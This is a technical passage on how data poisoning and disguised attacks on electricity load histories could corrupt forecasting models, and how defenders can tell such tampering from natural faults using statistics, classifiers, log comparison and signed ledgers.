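Many systems use a drift detector to decide when to retrain. When the detector finds early signs of change, the system starts saving recent data. If the change continues, the system replaces the old model with one trained on the saved data. An attacker who fakes a change could therefore make the system replace a good model with one trained on false data. An attacker could also hide a real change, for example by removing the demand of new data centers from the record. The model would then keep forecasting the old, lower demand.

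According to Korycki and Krawczyk, existing drift detectors can't distinguish real drift from drift that an attacker has simulated. They propose a detector designed to be less sensitive to false data and report good results. But they tested it on classification, in which a model sorts examples into categories, not on electricity demand.

Attackers can also adapt to the rule used to detect them. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) describes adversarial drift as a process in which the attacker first learns how the detection system behaves and then tries to evade it. If companies treat slow changes as harmless, a patient attacker has good reason to change the data slowly.

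### From a clue to a probability

Even a useful clue can leave an attack unlikely, because so few odd readings come from attackers. Bayes' rule shows how the two facts combine:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds are the odds of an attack before anyone considers the clue. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the clue is in an attack than in an innocent episode.

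Suppose 1 in 1,000 unusual episodes is an attack, and a certain clue is 20 times as likely to appear in an attack as in other episodes. The prior odds of an attack are 1 to 999, so the odds after seeing the clue are 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%.

Counting gives the same result. If the clue appears in 80% of attacks and 4% of innocent episodes, then among 1,000 unusual episodes that include one attack on average, it will appear in about 40 innocent episodes and an average of 0.8 attacks. An investigator would examine about 50 episodes for each attack found.

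The agencies' rule uses a sudden change as the clue to an attack. Suppose 90% of attacks on load records are sudden, but so are 80% of innocent episodes. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, and a sudden change raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.11%. The ratio would have to exceed 999 to make an attack more likely than all the innocent causes combined.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of attacks, since the incident reports discussed earlier contain no confirmed case. The table shows how much the answer depends on it:

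| Share of odd episodes that are attacks | Likelihood ratio 1 | Likelihood ratio 20 | Likelihood ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 1 in 5 | 20% | 83% | 99.6% |

The last row could apply to a company that has just found an intruder in its data archive. A sudden drop in the data then deserves an investigation, even if the company would treat the same drop as a routine fault in an ordinary month.

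Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several clues is valid only if the clues are independent once the cause is known. Two such clues with a ratio of 20 each give a combined ratio of 400, which raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 29%. If two screening rules both flag a reading because of the same jump, the second flag adds almost nothing, and the probability rises only to about 2%.

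CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published with partner agencies in December 2025, advises industrial operators to consider how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. It also warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human errors.

### What removing anomalies does

A 2% chance of an attack can justify a phone call or a look at the logs, but it is a weaker reason to delete data. A company that deleted every episode with the clue would remove about 49 episodes with other causes for each attack.

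That does no harm if the 49 are broken readings, which the modeller wants to remove anyway. But if they include cold snaps, the model loses its best information about extreme demand. The advice from NSA and its partners to remove anomalies therefore conflicts with their recommendation, in the same guidance, to use training data that represent all the relevant information. CISA and its partners also warn that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data. In load forecasting, many of those edge cases are storm hours, which an anomaly detector is likely to flag.

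The guidance also recommends checking datasets before accepting them and not storing suspicious data. A grid company that followed the second recommendation literally would lose the evidence of a forgery and any chance of restoring a real peak mistaken for an attack. It is safer to keep suspicious readings in a separate file that the training software doesn't use.

### A perfect copy

Suppose an attacker copies natural anomalies exactly, so that the altered data have the same sizes, lengths, shapes and timing as real faults. Any pattern $x$ in the data is then equally likely under both explanations:

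$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{natural})} = 1$$

Examining the data does not change the probability of an attack. A better algorithm would not help, because one that flagged 30% of the forged episodes would also flag 30% of the natural ones.

An analyst can use the differences between an imperfect forgery and natural episodes to detect an attack, but the overlap between the two limits how well any test can perform. If the distributions of forged and natural episodes overlap by 90%, no test based on those data can have a detection rate more than 10 percentage points above its false alarm rate. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of natural episodes could therefore catch at most 11% of forged ones.

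The limit applies only to the data the test uses, so a modeller may still be able to tell the causes apart with outage logs or data from neighbouring feeders. The argument is strongest when the modeller has only a single column of load values.

### Poisoned email and handwritten digits

Most research on finding poisoned data by its shape concerns classification, and the results are partly encouraging. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, tested a filter on two tasks, separating spam from legitimate email and separating handwritten 1s from 7s.

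The filter needs a small sample of data that somebody has checked. For each category, it measures the distances between the checked examples and sets a threshold that, for example, 99% of them pass. It then removes any new example beyond the threshold.

The researchers first used attacks designed to do as much damage as possible, with no attempt to avoid detection. They then tried a milder attack on the email data that only swapped the labels of randomly chosen messages. With poisoned examples equal to 20% of the original training set, a filter based on distances to a random sample gave these error rates:

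| Task and attack | No attack | Attack, no filter | Attack, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, most damaging attack | 11.2% | 19.5% | 11.6% |
| Digits, most damaging attack | 3.7% | 39.1% | 7.0% |
| Email, random label swaps | 11.2% | 18.0% | 14.9% |

On the email data, the filter removed about 95% of the error added by the most damaging attack, but less than half of that added by the random swaps. The swapped examples were harder to find because they were closer to genuine ones. Paudice and colleagues concluded that attackers face a trade-off between doing damage and avoiding detection.

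This trade-off probably applies to load data as well. Multiplying a reading by ten will do more damage than lowering it by 5%, but even simple screening will catch the larger change. The closest equivalent of a label swap would be to replace the load with a value that is normal on another day, while leaving the time and temperature unchanged. Each column would look ordinary by itself, so the error would lie only in the combination.

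The trusted sample is a bigger problem for load data. If a company checks one mild year by hand and trains the filter on it, the filter may remove data from the next severe storm. Even a sample that includes a storm may not prevent this, because a threshold that 99% of hours pass still excludes about 88 hours a year, enough to cover all 72 hours of a three-day cold snap.

### Attackers who know about the filter

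*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes attacks designed to evade filters that remove anomalous training data. The attacks got past several common types of filter. Adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the training data raised one spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%.

Anomaly detectors generally work well on points that arise independently, for example from natural noise, but an attacker can coordinate the altered points so that each one looks normal. A defence tested only on simple attacks can therefore give a false sense of security.

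Koh and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to a load history. They assumed an attacker who knew the training data, the test data and the training method, and who could add new examples, which is easy when the data are emails that anyone can send. A load history has one value for each hour, so an attacker has to overwrite true readings, and copies of those readings may survive elsewhere. Each false load also has to fit the weather and the hours around it, which limits the attacker's choices further.

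Some datasets were harder to attack than others. Earlier work had established mathematical limits on the damage for two image datasets. The studies discussed here don't seem to include comparable limits for load histories, and such limits would be difficult to establish for a dataset with only a few very cold hours.

Coordination among false values is weaker evidence of an attacker in load data than in a collection of unrelated emails, because natural faults on the grid often aren't independent. One storm can cause dozens of outages, and one broken data link can corrupt hundreds of consecutive readings.

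### Hats, tennis balls and cold snaps

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally, in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a naturally occurring feature. They studied image classifiers, where the trigger is a pattern that the attacker adds to some training images.

In the first example, researchers pasted hats onto some training images of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other images as cats when they added a hat. Since cats sometimes appear in hats, a detector would have no obvious reason to flag the altered cat images.

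In the second example, an attacker could exploit a link that already exists in untampered training data. Tennis balls in a widely used image collection are so closely associated with their own category that adding a ball to an unrelated picture can make a model label it "tennis ball".

A load model could have natural weaknesses of the same kind. Suppose it has correctly learned that demand is low on public holidays. Anyone who can mark an ordinary working day as a holiday could make the model forecast too little demand, even though all its training data were accurate. Searching the history for a planted pattern would find only real holidays.

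Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence depends on an assumption, stated or not. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the model. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that poisoned examples make the model less accurate on clean data. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Their own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples that contain it. To measure this, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the training set. In most tests, they removed the most suspicious 10% of examples. In one test, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger from about 20% to 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 percentage points.

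For load data, this assumption could easily lead a search to the wrong readings. The researchers use a rare dog breed as an example of a strong natural feature, because one extra picture quickly improves the model's accuracy on that breed. A severe cold snap is similar. In the invented winter used earlier, the forecast for 0°F depended far more on the single reading at 5°F than on any reading at 20°F. A search for the strongest feature might therefore select the cold snap whether or not anyone had altered its readings.

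The broader argument applies only partly to electricity data. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that almost no formal description exists of how image datasets are distributed, but grid engineers know much more about their data. Demand has to equal generation minus net exports, and the load on a feeder should match its customers' total consumption plus losses. A defender can justify assuming these relations, but using them requires other records besides the load series. A defender who has only the load series must rely on its shape and past behaviour, and the argument then applies almost fully.

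### What imitation costs the attacker

A defender can reply that an attacker who has to imitate natural faults can't change the data very much. If the usual outages on the feeder that normally carries 10 MW remove 4 MW for six hours, one forged outage lowers the year's recorded energy by 24 MWh, or 0.03%. The attacker would need about 180 of them to lower the annual average by 5%. If the feeder normally has 12 outages a year, somebody should notice the increase.

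An attacker who imitates an ordinary change in demand is also limited to the times when that change could occur. A slow fall in midday load could look like the effect of new solar panels, but a slow fall at 7 p.m. in January could not, because the sun has already set. Home batteries might explain part of the evening fall, and a company could check how many its customers have installed.

A convincing disguise can make an attack fail. A modeller who mistakes a forged outage for a real one will usually delete those hours or reconstruct the demand, so the false values never reach the model. The attacker may still have removed true readings, which matters most if they were recorded during rare weather.

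The main weakness in the defender's reply is that an attacker who cares only about extreme cold doesn't need 180 outages. In the earlier example of a two-year history with 20 hours below 10°F, altering 11 of those hours was enough to control the majority. Two forged six-hour outages would cover 12. A total of 14 outages instead of 12 wouldn't look unusual, so the defender would have to check when the outages happened as well as how many there were.

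### Twelve outages expected, 24 recorded

Counting works better against an attacker who needs many false faults. Suppose a feeder has 12 outages in an average year, and this year's record shows 24. If outages happen independently and at a constant average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution:

$$P(N = n) = \frac{e^{-12}\,12^{n}}{n!}$$

The chance of 24 or more on a given feeder is about 0.15%, or one year in 680. A company with 180 similar feeders would expect one of them to reach 24 by chance about every four years, so one such count is not strong evidence on its own that something has changed.

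It also isn't the probability that the cause is innocent, which the analyst needs a likelihood ratio to estimate. If an attacker's forgeries would double the expected number of outages to 24, a count of exactly 24 is about 103 times likelier with the attack than without it. Starting from odds of an attack of 1 to 999, that raises the probability of an attack to about 9%. The probability would be lower after accounting for ageing cables and careless contractors, which could also double the number of outages and are much more common than attackers.

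The larger problem is that storms cause outages in groups. Suppose the 12 outages normally come from three storms with four outages each. A year with 24 outages then needs only six storms instead of three, and the chance of six or more is 8.4%, or about one year in 12. If the forged outages also came in groups of four, the evidence for an attack would almost disappear:

| | Independent outages | Outages in groups of four |
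|---|---|---|
| Chance of 24 or more without an attack | 0.15% | 8.4% |
| Likelihood ratio for 24, if an attack doubles the rate | 103 | 3.2 |
| Probability of an attack, starting from 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.3% |

Real storms vary in size, which makes high counts even more common in years without an attack. An analyst can see this in past data by comparing the variance of the yearly counts with their average. For independent outages, the two should be about equal. In the example with groups of four, the variance is four times the average.

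Adding up outages across many feeders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a company expects 2,160 outages a year across 180 feeders, and an attacker adds one false outage to each feeder. If outages were independent, the standard deviation would be about 46, so 180 extra would stand out. But if each storm causes four outages on every feeder, one additional storm adds 720, and the attacker's 180 couldn't be distinguished from the normal variation between calm and stormy years.

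A better test takes the weather into account. Suppose a feeder averages 12 outages a year, ten in storms and two on calm days. If it has 24 this year and eight fall on calm days, storms can't explain those eight. If calm-day outages are independent, the chance of eight or more in a year is about 0.1%. The analyst would have a short list of dates to investigate, although a failing switch could still be the cause. An attacker could avoid this test by placing every forged outage in a storm, but would have to wait for a storm to do so.

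### Faults at convenient times

A similar test works for the timing of faults. Suppose five of a feeder's 12 outages fell on the 20 coldest days of the year. If outages were equally likely on every day, those 20 days would have fewer than one on average, and the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 3,500.

However, cold weather also causes outages, because ice brings down lines and heaters overload equipment. If an outage is five times as likely on one of the coldest days as on any other day, the chance of five or more rises to about 11%. The test therefore depends on knowing how much more often equipment fails in the cold, which a utility with records of few severe winters can't estimate precisely.

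Data gaps may be more informative than outages when the communication equipment is indoors and has backup power, since the cold should then matter less. A link that gets stuck and repeats its last value records too little load while demand is rising and too much while it is falling. If links got stuck at random times, both errors should occur. Suppose a link got stuck ten times during cold weather, always just before the evening rise, so that it recorded too little load each time. If each error had a 50% chance of being in either direction, the probability of all ten being too low would be about 1 in 1,000. There could still be an innocent cause, such as a data backup that overloads the link at 5 p.m. every day, but the analyst can check this by looking for the same problem on warm evenings.

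Analysts also have to choose such tests before they look at the data. If they check 100 unrelated patterns that each have a 1% chance of appearing by coincidence, they should expect to find about one. Repeating the test on the following winter's data would show whether the pattern was a coincidence, but by then the company may have been using a model for a year that was trained on the suspicious data.

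## Classifiers and computer logs that separate attacks from faults

Analysts can decide where to look by counting outages or checking when data gaps occur, but these checks don't identify the cause. Some researchers have tried to identify it by creating faults and attacks on a test grid, labeling each event, and training a classifier to tell them apart. Others compare the measurements with the logs of the computers that handled them.

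### A testbed with 37 scenarios

*Machine Learning for Power System Disturbance and Cyber-attack Discrimination* (Borges Hink, Beaver and colleagues, 2014) was an early attempt by researchers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Mississippi State University to help grid operators tell attacks from faults. Operators' judgement is less certain in an attack because the attacker tries to deceive them.

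The two institutions' public dataset comes from a testbed with two generators, two lines and four relays, which disconnect a line when they detect a fault. It has 78,377 rows in 15 files. Each row has 12 values from computer logs and 29 values for each relay and its phasor measurement unit, which records voltage and current with precise time stamps. The dataset's five categories are normal operation, physical faults or maintenance, and three types of attack (injecting false data, tripping a relay remotely and changing a relay's settings).

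Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, looked at five studies that used these data. The studies report scores of 0.89 to 0.94, some as accuracy and some as macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{2P_cR_c}{P_c+R_c}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories, $P_c$ is the share of alarms for category $c$ that are correct, and $R_c$ is the share of that category's examples that the classifier finds. Random guessing in proportion to the categories' sizes scores about $1/K$, which is 0.5 for two categories and 0.2 for five.

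### Near-copies in the test data

In all five studies, the training and test sets both included rows from every file. Rows from the same file can be almost identical, so a classifier can score well by recognizing near-copies of its training rows. Islam and Shihavuddin measured this effect on the simpler task of separating attacks from everything else. Their best model scored 0.905 when they split the data by row and 0.594 when they held out whole files for testing.

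In *Stop Early, Stay Simple*, Rashid, Hira and colleagues (2026) tested models for the five-category task on files not used in training. No model scored above 0.45, though that is well above random guessing. They point to two difficulties in the dataset but don't measure how much each one matters. The injected data are designed to resemble real faults, so those two categories are hard to separate. Every file also contains the same 37 scenarios, so even a classifier tested on new files has been trained on the same kinds of attack.

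The computer logs hardly helped. A model that used three of the relays scored 0.439, and one that used all four relays and the logs scored 0.440. By contrast, on a dataset from a digital substation at TU Delft in the Netherlands, network traffic alone gave a score of 0.867, and adding physical measurements and data on the computers' workload raised it to 0.908. Most of the attacks in that dataset send unusual network messages, and the researchers used labels on individual packets to mark when those attacks happened. Network data are less likely to reveal an attacker who changes a value in an archive with an ordinary database command.

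New studies still use the Mississippi and Oak Ridge data. *PTMTD* (2026) cuts them into 78,357 overlapping windows of 20 rows, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Neighbouring windows share 19 rows. A random split would leave about 96% of test windows with at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. Splitting by time would limit the overlap to windows near the boundary between the two sets.

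*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) found the same problem when it tested classifiers on attacks and faults in a partly real, partly simulated water system. One classifier's macro-F1 fell from 0.976 to 0.341 when the researchers replaced a random split with a chronological one, which was below the 0.465 that a model always giving the same answer would have scored. Detection of replayed old readings and carefully disguised false data was no better than chance when those types of attack were missing from the training data.

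### 22 seconds of simulated faults

Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, describe many earlier datasets, such as the 2014 study's, as too simple and say they leave out short-lived noise, timing errors and the imbalance between categories in real systems. Their public dataset, T4Tech, comes from a detailed simulation of a small grid with solar panels and a battery, with voltage and current measured 4,800 times a second.

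The dataset has 18 categories: normal operation, 11 kinds of short circuit and six attacks. The training recording lasts 22 seconds, and each fault or attack occurs once, for half a second. The researchers used 80% of the measurements for training and 20% for testing, with the same mix of categories in both. They therefore trained the models on about 1,920 of each event's roughly 2,400 measurements and tested them on the other 480. The two best models, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and a neural network, were 99.88% accurate, but they had already trained on most of each event.

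In a second, more demanding test, the models had to classify a new six-second recording with five events, and could leave parts unclassified when their confidence was below 60%. The neural network classified 98.8% of the recording with 99.86% accuracy. The random forest was almost as accurate but classified only 48.7% of the recording. Abukhousa and colleagues conclude that accuracy on stored data does not reliably predict performance in the field.

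All five events were of types the models had trained on, and no category covered innocent mistakes. Four of the six attacks change a ratio that converts a sensor's output into the current or voltage on the line. A technician who enters the wrong scaling constant causes the same kind of error. The other two falsify the GPS time signal, which might look like a clock fault. A classifier trained on these data can only label such errors as normal, a short circuit or an attack.

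### AdaptoNet and the missing measurements

In *AdaptoNet*, Elias, Rogers and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who disconnects a line and blocks measurements from the surrounding area. They simulated the attack on four standard test grids with 30 to 118 buses, the points where lines connect. They used realistic hourly load from six 100-hour periods, with 80 hours for training and 20 for testing.

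An ordinary neural network found disconnected lines with an F1 of 89–99% when it had all the measurements. When the researchers blocked the measurements for a tenth of the buses and entered zeros instead, its F1 fell below 12%. AdaptoNet receives a list of which measurements are available, along with the measurements themselves. With up to a fifth of the buses blocked, its F1 was 81–93% and its accuracy was 90–99%.

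The accuracy figures look better partly because most lines are working. In an area with 20 lines and one disconnected, a model that classified all 20 as working would be 95% accurate. Elias and colleagues therefore treat F1 as their main measure. They also chose the best alarm threshold for each area, which they say makes the results an upper bound for a system with a single threshold.

AdaptoNet identifies which lines are disconnected, but not whether an attack or a fault disconnected them. An ice storm that broke a line and its communication link could produce the same input as the simulated attack. The study is more useful as a warning that a model can treat a placeholder zero as a measurement. An archive should therefore store a missing reading as missing, with a separate column to show that it was unavailable.

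### From 216,000 measurements to one hourly total

A phasor measurement unit takes 30 to 60 measurements a second, according to El Mrabet and Ranganathan (2026), in *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system*. An hourly load history has one value for a period in which the unit would take up to 216,000 measurements. If a feeder carrying 10 MW lost all its load for half a second, the hourly average would fall by 0.014%, to 9.9986 MW, and would not show the details that a classifier uses to recognize a short circuit.

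Researchers also script the attacks in these datasets, choosing when each one begins and which values it changes, so a classifier learns the researcher's idea of an attack. None of the datasets was built to contain a load history that someone lowered by 5% on cold evenings over several winters, and a classifier can't learn to recognize that kind of poisoning without examples.

Attacks are also far too common in the data. *Data4Cyber* (2026), a dataset for local distribution grids, has 7,564 messages recorded during attacks and 4,998 during normal operation. On this mix, a classifier that caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else would be correct in 99.3% of its alarms. At the previous section's rate of one attack in 1,000 unusual episodes, only 9% of its alarms would be correct.

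Scripted attackers don't respond to the detector either. Islam and Shihavuddin tested a classifier based on a simulated quantum computer against two attacks. The first, designed for a different model, lowered the classifier's macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.52, while the second, designed with full knowledge of the classifier, lowered it to 0.01. Testing only the first attack would have made the classifier look robust.

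Attackers still have to keep their altered data consistent with the physics of the grid to pass the standard check for bad data. In Islam and Shihavuddin's tests on two simulated grids, the check flagged every row they had altered without regard to those physics. It also flagged every row with random noise, so it could not tell an attack from a noisy sensor.

A utility could still run a classifier on the fast measurements as they arrive and store its alarms beside the hourly totals. Years later, a modeller who found an odd hour could see whether the classifier had flagged a short circuit or a suspected attack at the time. The alarm would be one more piece of evidence to compare with outage logs and readings from neighbouring feeders.

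### Tracing a measurement through a program

In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs and Physical Measurements*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) follow a suspicious measurement through the software that uses it. The software they studied manages distributed energy resources, such as rooftop solar panels and household batteries. It requests measurements, performs calculations and sends instructions back to the equipment.

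Their method builds on taint analysis, which marks data from an outside source and then everything that a program calculates from it. In this short program, `x` comes from outside:

`x = get_input(); y = 1; z = x; w = y + z`

The analysis marks `x`, then `z` because it copies `x`, and then `w` because it depends on `z`. `y` stays unmarked because its value is fixed in the program.

Ordinary taint analysis needs to know where the suspicious data entered, which an incident report rarely states. Ahsan and colleagues begin in the middle of the program instead:

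1. Find the variables that hold the measurements named in the incident report, such as a generator's active and reactive power.
2. Trace backwards to the places where those values could have entered the program.
3. Trace forwards to the message that the program sends to the equipment.
4. Draw the connections as a graph and remove minor steps. In their example, this reduced 57 steps to 41.
5. Have an analyst use the recorded events to discard paths that have nothing to do with the incident.

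The analyst then compares three copies of each measurement: the field measurement, the value in the network packet that carried it, and the value in the program's log. If the packet and log agree but the field measurement differs, someone may have altered the data on the way. If all three agree, the software checks whether the value is unusual compared with a histogram of normal readings.

The last check is to trace the value through the program. An unusual input should produce unusual results in later calculations. If a result changes in a way that doesn't follow from the input, someone may have altered the program's memory while it was running.

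### Five cases, one of them wrong

Ahsan and colleagues tried the method on five invented incidents. The table gives the magnitude of the measurement, rounded to whole numbers:

| Case | True cause | Field measurement | Packet and program log | Later calculations | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment fault | 1,972,302 (abnormal) | Same | As expected | Fault |
| 2 | False data injection | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | As expected | False data injection |
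| 3 | Altered memory | Normal | Same | Reactive power changes unexpectedly | Altered memory |
| 4 | Altered memory | 1,243,590 (somewhat unusual) | Same | Active power changes unexpectedly | Altered memory |
| 5 | Equipment fault, with an altered packet | 1,972,302 (abnormal) | 1,896,739 | As expected | False data injection (wrong) |

In case 2, the value in the packet was 24% higher than the field measurement. Checking the program log alone would not have revealed the mismatch, because the log agreed with the packet. In case 3, the paper describes the values as consistent but, probably by mistake, gives the code for a mismatch between the packet and the log.

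In case 4, as in case 1, all three copies agreed and the value was unusual, which alone would suggest a fault. Only the unexpected change inside the program indicated an attack, which is why the analyst also has to follow the calculations.

Ahsan and colleagues designed case 5 to mislead the method. A real fault produced the abnormal field measurement, and an attacker then lowered the value in the packet by about 4%. Because the copies no longer agreed, the data did not match the pattern for a fault, and the analyst blamed the failure on false data injection. The conclusion was partly right, since the packet had been changed, but the change did not cause the failure. A company that acted on this conclusion might search its network for intruders and leave broken equipment in service.

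The analyst might prevent this mistake by checking the field measurement against the histogram even when the copies disagree. In case 5, the analyst would then find an abnormal field measurement as well as an altered packet, and could investigate two causes.

The opposite mistake, reporting an attack as a fault, would be harder to avoid. None of the five cases includes a sensor that an attacker has tampered with. Such a sensor would send the same false value to all three records, as in case 1, so the method would probably report a fault.

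These cases demonstrate the method but do not show how often it works. Ahsan and colleagues made up both the events and the patterns, and they give no accuracy figure. The method also depends on an analyst's experience, and missing logs or noisy measurements can lead to the wrong pattern. The researchers plan to build a larger test with a company from the industry.

### Four copies of one reading

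The same kind of comparison could help with a data history, provided the company keeps a copy at each stage. For the feeder whose load seems to fall from 10 to 6 MW, the copies might look like this:

| Meter's memory | Message received | Archive | Training file | Where the value changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10 MW | 10 MW | 6 MW | While preparing the training data |
| 10 MW | 10 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW | In the archive |
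| 10 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW | Between the meter and the central system |
| 6 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW | 6 MW | At the meter or its sensor, or the load really fell |

The first three rows show where the change happened but not what caused it. A bug in the cleaning software or an intruder who edited the training file would produce the same first row, but in either case the analyst would know which computer's access logs to read. In the last row, the copies don't help, so the analyst needs an independent measurement.

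The full comparison is rarely possible for old data, because meters have limited memory and few companies are likely to keep network packets for years. Companies would have to save this evidence before anyone had a reason to suspect the reading.

### Signed readings and signed corrections

The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies recommends a way to preserve some of this evidence, using cryptographic hashes, digital signatures and a ledger that only accepts new entries.

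A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. Changing 10 MW to 6 MW gives a completely different code, so anyone with the original hash can detect the change. However, an intruder who can replace both the reading and its hash can hide the edit. A digital signature prevents this by using a secret key:

$$s = \text{Sign}_{k}\big(H(m)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the reading with its time and meter number, $H(m)$ is its hash, $k$ is the secret key and $s$ is the signature. Anyone can check $s$ with the matching public key, but only someone with $k$ can produce it.

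The agencies advise organizations to sign the original data and have each person who makes a revision sign it. A permanent change should become a new entry, with a description of what changed, and the original should remain. If an engineer corrected a scaling constant, the ledger might contain these entries:

| Entry | Value | Key | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 MW | Feeder meter | Original reading |
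| 2 | 6 MW | Engineer | Scaling constant corrected |

One common way to protect the order of the entries is to include the previous entry's hash in the next one:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1},\ m_n,\ s_n)$$

If an intruder later removed entry 2 or changed its reason, every hash from that point on would change. An intruder who controlled the whole ledger could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to an outside organization. The agencies aim to prevent any single party from changing the data without detection.

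Before each training run, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the agencies advise stopping the training and auditing the whole database for changes.

Signatures would help with the US hourly demand record, where balancing authorities often correct old values. If each authority signed its corrections, a modeller who found that two downloads differed could confirm that the new value came from someone with the authority's key.

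If a company signed a day's 96 quarter-hour readings as a single batch, a failed check would show that something had changed that day but not which reading. Signing each reading separately would identify the altered one, but the company would have to store and check 35,040 signatures a year for each meter.

### A valid signature on a false reading

A signature shows that a value has not changed since someone or something with the key signed it. The value may already have been wrong:

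| What happened | Result of the check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A disk error changed the stored reading | Signature fails | Whether the change was accidental |
| An intruder without a key edited the archive | Signature fails | Whether the change was accidental |
| An intruder used an engineer's stolen key | Valid correction in the engineer's name | Who used the key |
| The meter lost one of its three phases | Valid original reading | Whether the reading is true |
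| A customer tampered with the meter's wiring | Valid original reading | Whether the reading is true |
| The communication link failed | No reading to check | Why it is missing |

A failed signature therefore doesn't prove an attack. But a changed value with a valid new signature is very unlikely to come from a disk error, because random damage would almost never produce a valid signature. A person or program with access to the key must have signed the change. The signature can't be used to tell whether the change was meant to correct a mistake or poison the data.

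A meter signs whatever it measures. If a meter on a 9 MW feeder stops measuring one of three evenly loaded phases, it reads and signs 6 MW. An attacker who changes the meter's scaling constant to two-thirds of the correct value gets the same signed reading. The ledger would preserve the false value in both cases.

The agencies acknowledge this limit when they discuss content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits. The credentials provide context but don't establish that the content is true. Establishing that a load reading is true still requires comparing it with other physical records, such as those from customers' meters or neighbouring feeders.

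Signing also can't expose earlier tampering. If a company signs ten years of old readings today, future users can detect any changes made after that, but poisoned values already in the archive will get valid signatures too.

Provenance records are still valuable because an intruder can no longer change thousands of archived readings unnoticed. The intruder would have to steal a key, whose use would leave a trace, or tamper with the meters.

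### Poland, 29 December 2025

An attack on Polish energy sites could look like a communication fault in a data history, as could the 2019 interruptions at sPower. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large power station that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, which investigates computer security incidents in Poland, found that the attackers aimed only to cause destruction.

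The attackers entered the substations that connect the wind and solar farms to the grid. According to Help Net Security's *Poland's energy control systems were breached through exposed VPN access* (2026), they installed corrupted firmware, deleted files and reset devices to factory settings. The farms lost contact with the distribution companies that monitor them. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* reports that the farms kept producing electricity.

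A data history that relied on those links would have a gap, or perhaps the last reading repeated for hours. Poland was having low temperatures and snowstorms at the time, and a storm could explain why many sites lost contact on the same day. An analyst with only the generation data and a weather record could reasonably conclude that snow or ice had broken the links.

How the archive fills the gap affects a model more than the attackers' motive does. Suppose 30 farms were each producing 10 MW when they lost contact, and the archive stored zeros for the next 24 hours. The record would be missing 7,200 MWh of generation. A model of wind and solar output might learn that farms stop producing in cold, snowy weather. If the operator calculated demand by subtracting net exports from generation, as US balancing authorities do, its demand figures would also be 300 MW too low.

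Attackers caused this gap deliberately, but to damage equipment rather than to mislead a model, so it is neither natural corruption nor poisoning. A modeller can treat the missing hours like any other communication gap and reconstruct them, preferably from the farms' own meters if those readings survived.

The readings from before the gap need more care than they would if an ordinary fault had caused it, because an intruder who can damage a substation's controllers may also be able to change the values they report. CERT Polska's account contains no sign that this happened, but the company should compare those readings with another source before training a model on them.

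Investigators established the cause from the damaged devices and the traces the attackers left in them. In August 2026, CERT Polska published its findings on a second heat and power plant that attackers had hit in December 2025. That investigation took more than three months and uncovered a new route of attack through a private mobile data network. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Follow up Report 2025* says analysts worked backwards from the visible effects to find how the attackers got in.

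A company that retrained its model every month would have used the December data several times before such an investigation ended. It could at first label the missing hours "communication gap, cause unknown" and add a signed entry once investigators found the cause. Anyone who later trained a model on that winter's data would know which sites the attackers had entered and which readings to check.
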